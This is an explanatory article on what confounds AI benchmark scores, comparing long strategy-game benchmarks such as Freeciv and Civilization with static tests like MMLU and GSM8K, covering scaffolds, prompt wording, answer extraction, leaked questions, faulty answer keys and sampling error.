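# Confounding variables in game benchmarks for AI agents, compared with static tests such as MMLU and GSM8K

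## What is being measured when an AI agent plays Freeciv or answers MMLU?

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are standard tasks with scoring rules. Many benchmarks are static tests, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions with known answers, each independently of the rest. MMLU and GSM8K are two of the best known. Other benchmarks put the model into a long strategy game such as Freeciv, where one result depends on hundreds of turns and often thousands of decisions.

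A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs other software to connect it to a game like Freeciv. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its memory, plans and calls helper models. The interface is what the game shows and which actions or tools it offers. The scaffold and interface together make up the harness, and a model with the software that lets it act over many steps is an agent. A game score therefore measures how an agent performs in a particular game against particular opponents, although most people who read the score want to know about the model.

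### One question from each static test

MMLU stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and set aside 14,079 of them as the test proper. Many come from practice material for real exams. One high school mathematics item asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76. (Anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends gets 75.)

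In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The evaluator takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's choice, so the model does not have to write anything. The score is the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing would score about 25%. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9% in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 90%, partly by educated guess.

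GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems, with about 1,000 kept for testing. People wrote them for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? This morning's milk is 68 − 18 = 50 gallons, so the total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons and earned 176 × $3.50 = $616.

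Guessing has almost no value because there are no options to pick from. The evaluator checks only the final number, so a model can score a point by reaching 616 through faulty reasoning, or miss it by reasoning soundly and then slipping in the last multiplication. The score also depends on the answer key being right. Another sample problem in the paper gives 11 as the answer, but the correct answer is 14.

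In MMLU and GSM8K, a model's answer to one question does not change the next question. There is no opponent, and one pass through the test yields a thousand or more separate observations. But a correct answer to a question about a rule is weak evidence that the model will apply the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of operations but still gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Liam Wilkinson, who helped build a benchmark in Civilization VI, starts from a similar distinction in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). In his view, we have a reasonable idea of what these systems know, but a much poorer idea of whether they can hold a plan across hundreds of decisions.

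### A game of Freeciv

Freeciv is a free, open-source, turn-based game in the style of Sid Meier's *Civilization*. Each player leads a civilization, starting with two Settlers, two Workers and an Explorer under the ruleset that most of the studies here use. Settlers found cities. Citizens work the land around a city for food, production and trade, and the city produces buildings and more units. Researching technologies unlocks further buildings and units. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 87 technologies. Players can also sign treaties, swap technologies, form alliances and go to war.

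Most of the map starts out hidden. A tile can be unexplored, explored but out of sight, or in view of one of the player's units or cities. Random events and the other players add to the uncertainty. Those players may be other agents or Freeciv's built-in, rule-based AI.

A player can win Freeciv by conquering everyone else, being the first to launch a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, or having the highest score at the turn limit. The game computes this score throughout play from factors such as citizens, technologies, culture and wonders (unique buildings that require a lot of production). The terminal score is the score when the game ends.

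A ruleset is a set of data files that defines the units, buildings, technologies and other parts of the game, so the same program can run quite different games. Each Settlers unit takes two citizens under civ2civ3, Freeciv's default ruleset, and one under the older classic ruleset. Civ2civ3 also requires more space between cities, which makes early expansion harder. Freeciv scores from different rulesets therefore measure performance in different games.

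The number of possible decisions also grows during the game. Qi and colleagues estimate about 20,000 possible combinations of orders for the starting units, and at least 10^166 for a civilization with 100 units and 50 cities.

### From observation to action

CivRealm, the software that Qi and colleagues built to connect agents to Freeciv, can describe the game in text. Each turn begins with a few sentences saying how many units of each type the nation has, how many cities it has and their total size, how many enemies are in sight, and whether anyone is attacking. CivRealm then describes each unit and city. A unit's description lists the actions it can take now and gives two maps, a detailed one of the surrounding 5 × 5 tiles and a coarser one that divides 15 × 15 tiles into nine blocks. Positions are relative, so "tile_north_1_east_1" is the tile one step north and one step east.

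The scaffold turns this into a prompt. BaseLang, a simple scaffold from the same paper, gives every unit its own instance of the language model with its own history. The model writes a thought, then its reasoning, then a command. The command either searches a store of manual pages and past experience or picks an action from the list.

To move unit 121 north, for example, the scaffold sends three items, (unit, 121, move North), to a proxy program, which passes them to the game server. The server moves the unit and updates what the player can see. The same cycle repeats for the next unit, and for cities, research and diplomacy as needed, until the agent ends the turn. Ending the turn is itself an action, and choosing it too early leaves units idle.

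Nearly every step here involved a human design decision. For example, the detailed map could have been 7 × 7 tiles, or one instance of the model could have commanded all the units. Qi and colleagues built a second scaffold, Mastaba, which adds an "advisor" model that reviews the whole nation each turn and sends suggestions to the models that control individual units and cities. These design choices can all affect the score, even though they aren't part of the model under test.

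### Three environments, two with the same name

Freeciv itself appears mostly through two pieces of research software. CivRealm is the older. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, built the newer one, CivHarness, in which the agent is one of four players on a map of 1,000 tiles, the other three are built-in AI players at a fixed difficulty, and a full game lasts 120 turns. CivHarness can save a position, branch from it with different decisions, and replay each branch. The same saved position, seed and sequence of actions reproduce the same state. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the map and the combat rolls.)

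*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), called CivBench V from here on, uses eight-player games of Civilization V. The model acts as a strategist. Each turn it receives a written report and can choose which kind of victory to pursue, what to research, which policies to adopt, and how much weight to give to priorities such as offense or expansion. The built-in AI then moves the units and runs the cities. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that they rate the model together with its set-up, not the model alone.

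*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) presents CivBench VI, a different benchmark that shares the CivBench name and uses Civilization VI. A single agent plays the whole game against built-in AI opponents through 76 tools, sometimes for more than 300 turns. Every agent gets the same written playbook, and each scenario has fixed map and game seeds. The agent sees only the information it requests. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson recounts a game in which the agent had a dominant trade network and alliances on every border but did not notice French culture spreading for a hundred turns. France won even though the agent levelled Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305.

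The shared name can mislead anyone searching the literature, because a "CivBench result" could come from either. ClashAI, a live scoreboard for matches between models, also calls its Civilization matches CivBench.

CivBench V reports strength as Elo ratings, a scale familiar from chess. An Elo rating is a number fitted from results, and the difference between two ratings predicts who beats whom. If d is one player's rating minus the other's, then

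expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. So a lead of 100 points means an expected result of about 64%. A lead of 200 means about 76%, and 400 about 91%.

This formula uses only the differences between ratings. CivBench V sets the built-in AI's rating at 1500, but that number is arbitrary, so a 1500 there is not comparable to a 1500 in chess. Chen and colleagues also fit their ratings to players' relative standing within a game, using estimated chances of victory over its course. On the usual scale, then, 64% is roughly the chance of coming out ahead of one given rival, not the chance of winning an eight-player game, which is one in eight for equal players.

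### What goes into the score

Within one benchmark and one ruleset, a game result depends on at least six things:

score = f(model, scaffold, interface, seed, opponents, length)

Length means the number of turns. The model's sampling also adds randomness, since the same prompt can produce different replies. A static test still needs a prompt and a way of reading the answer, but it has no map, rivals or turn limit.

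Suppose model A scores higher than model B. People use "confounding" to describe several different problems with that comparison that need different remedies.

A confounder is something that differs along with the models and also affects the score, so that its effect looks like the model's. Imagine that model A plays Freeciv under Mastaba and model B plays under BaseLang. Write f(A, M) for the score of model A under Mastaba, f(B, L) for model B under BaseLang, and hold everything else equal. Then

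f(A, M) − f(B, L) = [f(A, M) − f(B, M)] + [f(B, M) − f(B, L)]

The first bracket compares the models under one scaffold. The second is only the effect of changing model B's scaffold, and the published gap includes both. This is a serious worry in Freeciv, because Qi and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo, under two scaffolds, and the one called Mastaba built the larger civilization. Playing more games would estimate the published gap more precisely, but it would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold.

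*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. The previous version ran every model in one neutral harness, but v0.2 runs each laboratory's models in that laboratory's own coding tool, such as Claude Code for Claude models and Codex for GPT models. This may well be the right comparison for someone choosing between products, but it confounds comparisons of models across laboratories, because the harness changes along with the model. The gap between two GPT models does not have this problem, because both run in Codex.

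Random noise differs from confounding because it does not depend on which model is playing. If each Freeciv game uses a new random map, model A might start in a fertile valley and model B on a cramped island, which can easily decide a single game. Over many games this luck evens out, and playing four times as many roughly halves the error. Giving both models the same starting positions removes some of the noise without extra games. Liu and colleagues do this, with each agent playing eight games from each of 45 starting positions. If model A always got the valley and model B always got the island, the map seed would be a confounder, and playing more games would no longer help.

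An interaction occurs when a change helps one model but harms or does not help another. In Freeciv, Mastaba's advisor might raise the score of a model that loses track of the nation as a whole, but lower the score of one that already keeps track, by giving it mediocre advice to deal with. In CivBench V, Chen and colleagues measured an interaction when they tested a set-up in which a weaker helper model summarizes parts of the game report for the strategist. It raised the rating of Kimi-K2.5 and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough to reverse their order. Giving every model the same scaffold removes the confounder but not the interaction, because the experimenter still has to pick a scaffold, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

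The last problem is that the score may measure the wrong skill, even in a perfectly controlled experiment with identical scaffolds, identical seeds and a thousand games per model. Qi and colleagues trained a Freeciv agent by trial and error, and it learned to raise its score mainly by producing units. Founding more cities would have been the stronger long-term plan, but it temporarily lowers population and therefore the score. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. In Freeciv, about a quarter of the pairs for which they could determine the better position were traps. A benchmark that stopped the game early and used the current score would favour quick points over investment.

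Playing to the end helps, but even the final score is a proxy for winning. Freeciv decides a game on score only if nobody has conquered the world or launched the spacecraft first. Chen and colleagues found that in Civilization V, a player's share of the total score predicts the winner reasonably well for military domination victories but poorly for all others.

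## Apart from ability, what moves a score on MMLU or GSM8K?

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, like game scores, depend on more than the model. They also depend on how the evaluator words the prompt, limits the length of the reply and extracts the answer, and on the answer key, which may contain errors. Some of the evaluator's choices move the score by tens of points. Knowing how far a score would move by chance helps in judging the size of these effects.

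### Sampling error

Treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a large pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score's standard error is roughly how far it tends to lie from the score the model would get on the whole pool of questions the test was drawn from. The MMLU test set that *The Order Effect (2025)* uses has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the original paper counted. At 90% correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/14,042) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at 95% correct the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,319) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which is about ±0.5 points for MMLU and ±1.2 for GSM8K.

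The error gets this small because the questions are independent. Bad luck on one question doesn't carry over to the next, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. A single pass also takes little computing time. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a run of an open model.

The formula fails when questions come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a corrected version:

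SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. MGSM, for example, has 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. A model that misreads a problem in French will often misread it in German too. For Anthropic models, Miller found a naive standard error of 0.86 points on MGSM and a clustered one of 1.62, 1.88 times as large. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, the 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 2,500/1.88² ≈ 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05.

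When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can gain some precision back by comparing them question by question. If r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models score near 95% on GSM8K and their per-question results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.6 points. It would be 0.85 points if they had answered unrelated sets of questions. Even with the smaller error, a one-point lead could easily be luck.

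### The prompt and its worked examples

An MMLU prompt often begins with five solved questions. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same five examples in five different orders and scored it on the same 1,000 MMLU questions each time. The scores were 35.8%, 51.0%, 48.0%, 69.8% and 68.9%. The examples' original order scored lowest. The standard error for 1,000 questions is at most 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the 34-point spread. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that replacing only the character that separates the examples can shift accuracy by about 30 points.

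Leaving out the examples avoids both problems, and recent models seem to lose little on math without them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting (2025)* varied the number and quality of the examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. Better examples beat the standard eight, but a prompt with no examples did about as well or better in most configurations.

Small changes to a prompt can lower even the strongest models' scores. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models with changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, and paraphrases. A language model checked the altered questions, with human annotators checking the riskier changes, and 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the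 most harmful change to individual words lowered its score by 6.5 points, and GPT-5's by 9.3 points with its reasoning set to a minimum. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lost 9.4. The strong models did better with stray characters around the prompt, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 1.9 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by as much as 21.6.

Uneven losses like these can change which model ranks first. A single change of wording altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with almost equal scores, so it doesn't mean that most rankings are worthless. It does show that giving every model the same prompt, like giving every model the same scaffold, removes prompt differences as a confounder but leaves the interaction between prompt and model.

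### The order of the options

A model's score on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU can depend on the order of the answer options, which should make no difference. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found a gap of 13.1 points between the best and worst orderings for GPT-4, even where its accuracy exceeded 90%. These were extreme cases, since the experimenters picked the orderings knowing the right answers.

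In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) ran a fairer check on newer models. They drew 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 1,140 in all, and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same option, whatever its position, in every rotation. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20.3% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5% and Llama-3.1-8B on 54.7%. Options such as "all of the above" make little sense at the top of the list, but only 78 questions have one, too few to account for most of the flips.

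The effect on the total score is much smaller, because many flips cancel out. Hanna and Feng also measured each model's accuracy with the correct answer at A, B, C and D. The standard deviation of these four percentages was only 2.0 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Option order therefore affects the overall accuracy of these two models fairly little, even though it changes about a fifth of their individual answers. Both are their makers' smaller models, and the flagships of 2026 may well flip less.

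### Reading the answer

After a model replies, a program has to find the answer in the text. Verma isolated this step by saving Qwen3-8B's replies to all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and scoring the same text with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

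A bad extraction rule can also help one model more than another. *Same Answer, New Box (2026)* examines an extractor that returns the entire reply if it finds no boxed answer. The scorer then reads only the first character, so a reply that opens with "Answer" is scored as choosing option A. Across 33,000 multiple-choice replies, 7.0% of those from the base models received credit this way, compared with 4.6% of those from the same models after further training. The rule therefore made the training look less useful than it was.

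MMLU's original procedure scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. This works only if the letter is the next thing the model would write. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions using both letter probabilities and written answers, in a chat format that didn't reliably put the letter first. The model scored 77.2% with written answers and 21.1% with letter probabilities, which is worse than guessing. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so evaluators can't apply one fixed correction to every model.

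Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts may also come from how answers are scored. A reworded prompt can lead the model to phrase a correct answer in a way that the scoring program fails to recognize. *Flaw or Artifact? (2025)* compared rigid matching with a language model as judge, and concluded that rigid matching greatly exaggerates prompt sensitivity. Scoring can't explain all of it, since Romanou and colleagues still found losses when they asked for only the answer letter. But the scoring rule is easy to check, because evaluators can save the replies and rescore them as often as they like. They can't do the same with a misread command in a Freeciv game, because the next position already depends on it.

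### Leaked questions

MMLU and GSM8K are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. Unlike the effect of a bad prompt, the effect of a leak stays with the model, so a model trained on the questions has an advantage even when the evaluator treats every model identically. Evaluators can measure this advantage directly by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing scores.

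In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new set of problems to match GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote similar ones without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers removed any problem on which the answers disagreed. They then selected problems whose answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, leaving 1,205 problems, called GSM1k. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

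The worst models still scored about 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while the frontier models of 2024 showed almost no drop. The laboratories behind the frontier models may have filtered their training data better, or their models may have been good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd if the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. Leaks don't fully explain the weaker models' scores either, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Newer models have no current GSM1k ranking because Scale AI's *Math* page, which hosted one, has been out of date since January 2025.

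Changing old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Most models scored lower than on the originals, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that one cause was the original questions leaking into training data. More controversially, they argued that language models imitate the reasoning in their training data instead of reasoning logically.

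The statistics are weaker than 5,000 questions suggest. The variants come in 100 clusters of 50, and the baseline is just 100 questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted, for each one,

log-odds(correct) = a_t + b × V + c × D

where a_t is the baseline for template t, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and D measures how many digits the question's numbers contain. Without the D term, b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Including D removed the significance of b for half of the eight. So a test designed to detect leaks was partly detecting trouble with long arithmetic. (These are all older models with under 30 billion parameters.)

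Mirzadeh and colleagues' most famous result came from adding a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't change the answer. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop for any model was 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeats this test with models available in March 2026. The original clauses were never public, so the paper used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, and at first found similar drops. But many of the new clauses were ambiguous. If a problem gives a price and adds that the item cost €12 last month, a careful reader might wonder which price to use. After a second model removed the ambiguous cases, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The filter left only 117 of 945 questions, which is too few to rule out a drop of a few points but enough to rule out one of 30. A different auditing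 model would have kept about three times as many.

### Room to reason, and a calculator

Most models need to write down the steps of a GSM8K problem. Evaluators usually set a limit on the length of the reply, in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Limit in tokens | Replies cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
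| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The 256-token limit in the table is a realistic mistake. It was the default in the evaluation software that Zhang and colleagues used, and they raised it to 1,000 after noticing that some models couldn't finish. A low limit hurts scores more when a model reasons at length before answering. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% at 256 tokens because it used all its tokens before reaching an answer. Verma found that raising the limit above about 1,000 tokens made no difference with thinking mode off.

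A model can answer an MMLU question with a single letter, but it often scores higher if it reasons first. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, asking for reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 81.8% to 89.1%, but Qwen2.5-7B's by only 1.0 point. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.5% without reasoning. Comparing GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning to Claude Haiku 4.5 without it would therefore put GPT-4.1 mini nearly 5 points ahead, although it was behind when both answered directly.

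A score can also depend on whether the model has to do its own arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues took the eight models whose scores dropped significantly on problems with large numbers, asked them to write a short Python program instead of working out the answer in words, and then ran the program. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of them. Whether this score is fairer depends on its purpose. A school might care whether a model can multiply unaided, but most people using one to plan a budget would be happy for it to use a calculator.

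### Wrong keys and scores near the ceiling

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The resulting set of 5,700 questions, MMLU-Redux, includes labels for faults such as a wrong answer in the key, no correct option, several correct options, or a reference to a missing equation. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty, but the rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key. When only the sound virology questions were counted, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. There are just 43 of these questions, so each is worth over two points and the new ranking isn't reliable either.

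A perfect model would score about 93.5% on MMLU if it disagreed with the answer key on every faulty question. In practice it would match the key on some of them, so the real ceiling is somewhat higher. For a model that scores 90%, faulty questions could still account for as much as two thirds of the missing 10 points.

GSM8K has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) ran several strong models on subsets of 15 popular tests and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One removed problem begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. That count is a minimum, since they didn't inspect questions where every model agreed with the key. On average, models made 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions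 and 5.2 on the cleaned set, which the paper calls a platinum benchmark, so faulty questions accounted for nearly half of the apparent errors.

Bad questions probably account for a larger share of the best models' errors. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made 2 errors on the 274 remaining questions. If the bad questions added about 5 more, as they did for the average model, they caused about five of its seven original errors. A score near the ceiling therefore depends mostly on flaws in the answer key. Moving from 95% to 96% on GSM8K takes 13 more answers that match the key, and a model can gain some of them by making the same mistakes as the key's author.

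But some of the errors were real failures, which people would miss if they blamed bad questions for all of the last 5%. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. If 4,422 students need buses with 6 seats each, the answer is 737, but the model gave 738. On similar problems where the answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

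By early 2025, the best scores were above 90% on MMLU and around 95% on GSM8K, and Vendrow and colleagues note that some frontier model releases had already omitted GSM8K. Much smaller models have since caught up. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a GSM8K score of 96.06% that the company PrismML reported for a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. GSM8K therefore has little room left to distinguish between frontier models.

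MMLU still varies with wording, though, and Romanou and colleagues measured how much of its variation this accounts for. Let Y be 1 when a model answers a question correctly under one wording and 0 when it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item measures variation from questions that are consistently easier or harder for the model, and V_prompt measures variation from answers that change with the wording. A question that the model always gets right adds nothing to V_prompt, and one that it gets right with half of the wordings adds the most. On MMLU, V_prompt made up more than half of the total across the models the researchers tested. They ran each wording only once, so that share includes some randomness in the replies. They interpret the large share as a sign of saturation. In their view, many models now know about the same amount of the material in MMLU, so a large part of the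 difference between them comes from how well they tolerate odd wording.

Researchers still use both tests to check whether compression has made a model worse. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed version scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. None of these differences is much larger than one standard error.

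## How much of a game score comes from the scaffold around the model?

An MMLU evaluator chooses one prompt format and uses it for every question. In a long game, the scaffold writes a new prompt for each decision, based on everything that has happened so far. If the scaffold leaves an approaching army out of the prompt on turn 20, the agent may lose a city and still be without it on turn 100. In the largest Freeciv comparison so far, changing only the scaffold raised one model's score by as much as 74%.

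### What a scaffold does at each step

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the work of a harness as a loop. Let s_t be everything on record at step t, including the history, any notes and the state of the task. Then

context: c_t = C(s_t)

action: a_t = the model's reply to c_t

update: s_(t+1) = U(s_t, a_t)

and the loop repeats until a stopping rule T(s_t) ends it. The harness supplies C, U and T, and the model supplies only a_t. The model never sees s_t itself, so it remembers an earlier turn only if C puts that turn into the context.

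Building the context means choosing what to leave out. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full description of a late Freeciv position takes more than 15,000 tokens per step. A scaffold can send the full description every time, or send a summary and let the model look up the rest. It also has to shorten the history of earlier steps, which otherwise grows until it no longer fits. Wang and colleagues turned off summaries of old steps for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on tasks that involve working through hospital web pages. The history overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts, and the success rate fell from 44% to 5%.

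Some scaffolds also call helper models or store lessons from one game for the next. Scaffolds differ, too, in how they handle mistakes and when they end the model's turn. In SAGA, an illegal order goes back to the model for up to five attempts, after which the unit does nothing. In CivBench V, the model's turn ends once it sets a strategy or keeps the old one, or after five steps.

### One small model under five scaffolds

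Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B under five scaffolds in 120-turn games of Freeciv. Each agent had the same opponents, starting positions and menu of actions. Of the 1,800 games planned, 1,684 finished and the rest failed for technical reasons.

| Scaffold | Terminal score | Games in which the agent was eliminated | Decisions rejected as illegal | Model calls per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.6 | 26.2% | 5.7% | 1.00 |
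| Reflexion | 10.2 | 15.1% | 36.7% | 1.01 |
| Mastaba | 11.3 | 16.2% | 24.7% | 4.00 |
| BaseLang | 11.7 | 12.4% | 16.2% | 1.00 |
| SAGA | 13.2 | 8.8% | 41.6% | 1.10 |

With direct prompting, the model gives an action straight away. With BaseLang, it writes out its reasoning first, which accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points between direct prompting and SAGA. Liu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode, so a model that reasons by default might gain much less from BaseLang. With Reflexion, the model criticizes its own play. Mastaba used four times as many calls as BaseLang and scored slightly lower.

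Part of SAGA's gain over direct prompting comes from surviving more games, since an eliminated agent scores zero. Dividing each score by the share of games survived gives about 10.3 for direct prompting and 14.5 for SAGA, so the gap among surviving agents is closer to 4 points. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.4 after training on Freeciv, so none of the scaffolds came near the limit of what a model of that size can do in the game.

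Mastaba, the scaffold with an advisor, condenses the map into blocks of tiles. Liu and colleagues' version makes several advisor calls, then one more call to summarize their advice. Jin and colleagues object that the blocks show how crowded a region is but not which enemy unit threatens which city.

SAGA adds three things. An ordinary program finds which units and cities are near each other and describes their distance and direction in short sentences, so the model doesn't have to do arithmetic on coordinates. A planner reads a digest of the position, looks up details as needed, and sends separate plans to six controllers for technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. Because the plans are separate, an approaching army should change the military plan without stopping a city from finishing its granary. Finally, every six turns the scaffold checks progress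 and sets new goals with deadlines, such as three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

The same model plays all of these roles, but each role's prompt contains strategic advice from human experts. Jin and colleagues say that a language model can't reliably do the planning and goal-setting without this advice. Some of SAGA's score therefore reflects its designers' knowledge of Freeciv.

### How far to trust the Freeciv comparison

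Liu and colleagues rewrote the four published scaffolds for their own interface, using their own prompts, which may have put the more elaborate ones at a disadvantage. SAGA's 41.6% rejection rate seems to be a result of this. The original SAGA sends an illegal order back to the model, but the rewritten version averaged only 1.10 calls per decision, so it probably didn't do this often. SAGA might have scored well above 13.2 if it had been better adapted to the interface.

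Jin and colleagues found a bigger lead for SAGA over Mastaba in their own test, 56% compared with 17% in Liu and colleagues' study. Each scaffold played ten 150-turn games on one map with a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. SAGA averaged 60.7 and Mastaba 39.0, each with a standard deviation of about 14. The scores themselves aren't comparable between the two studies because the model, map, opponents and game length all differ. Jin and colleagues also rewrote every rival scaffold, and they had more reason to tune their own. SAGA's lead over its two strongest rivals, CoS (47.8) and HIMA (43.7), which came from real-time strategy games, was not statistically significant.

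They also removed SAGA's parts one at a time. The score fell to 45.3 without the sentences about the map, 45.1 without the six-turn goals, and 30.9 without the ability to look up details. The last score is below every rival scaffold's average, so a planner designed around lookups does very badly without them. The three losses add up to 60.8 points, slightly more than SAGA's entire score. They can't be separate contributions, because each part depends on the others.

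A repeat with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, allows a rough comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the model:

| | SAGA | Better of CoS and HIMA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 60.7 | 47.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| Gap | 9.5 | 19.0 | |

The scaffold mattered slightly more than the model in this case. GPT-4o-mini with SAGA finished slightly ahead of Doubao-Seed-1.8 with the better rival scaffold. With so few games, that lead could easily be luck, but someone who saw only those two scores would rank the models in the wrong order.

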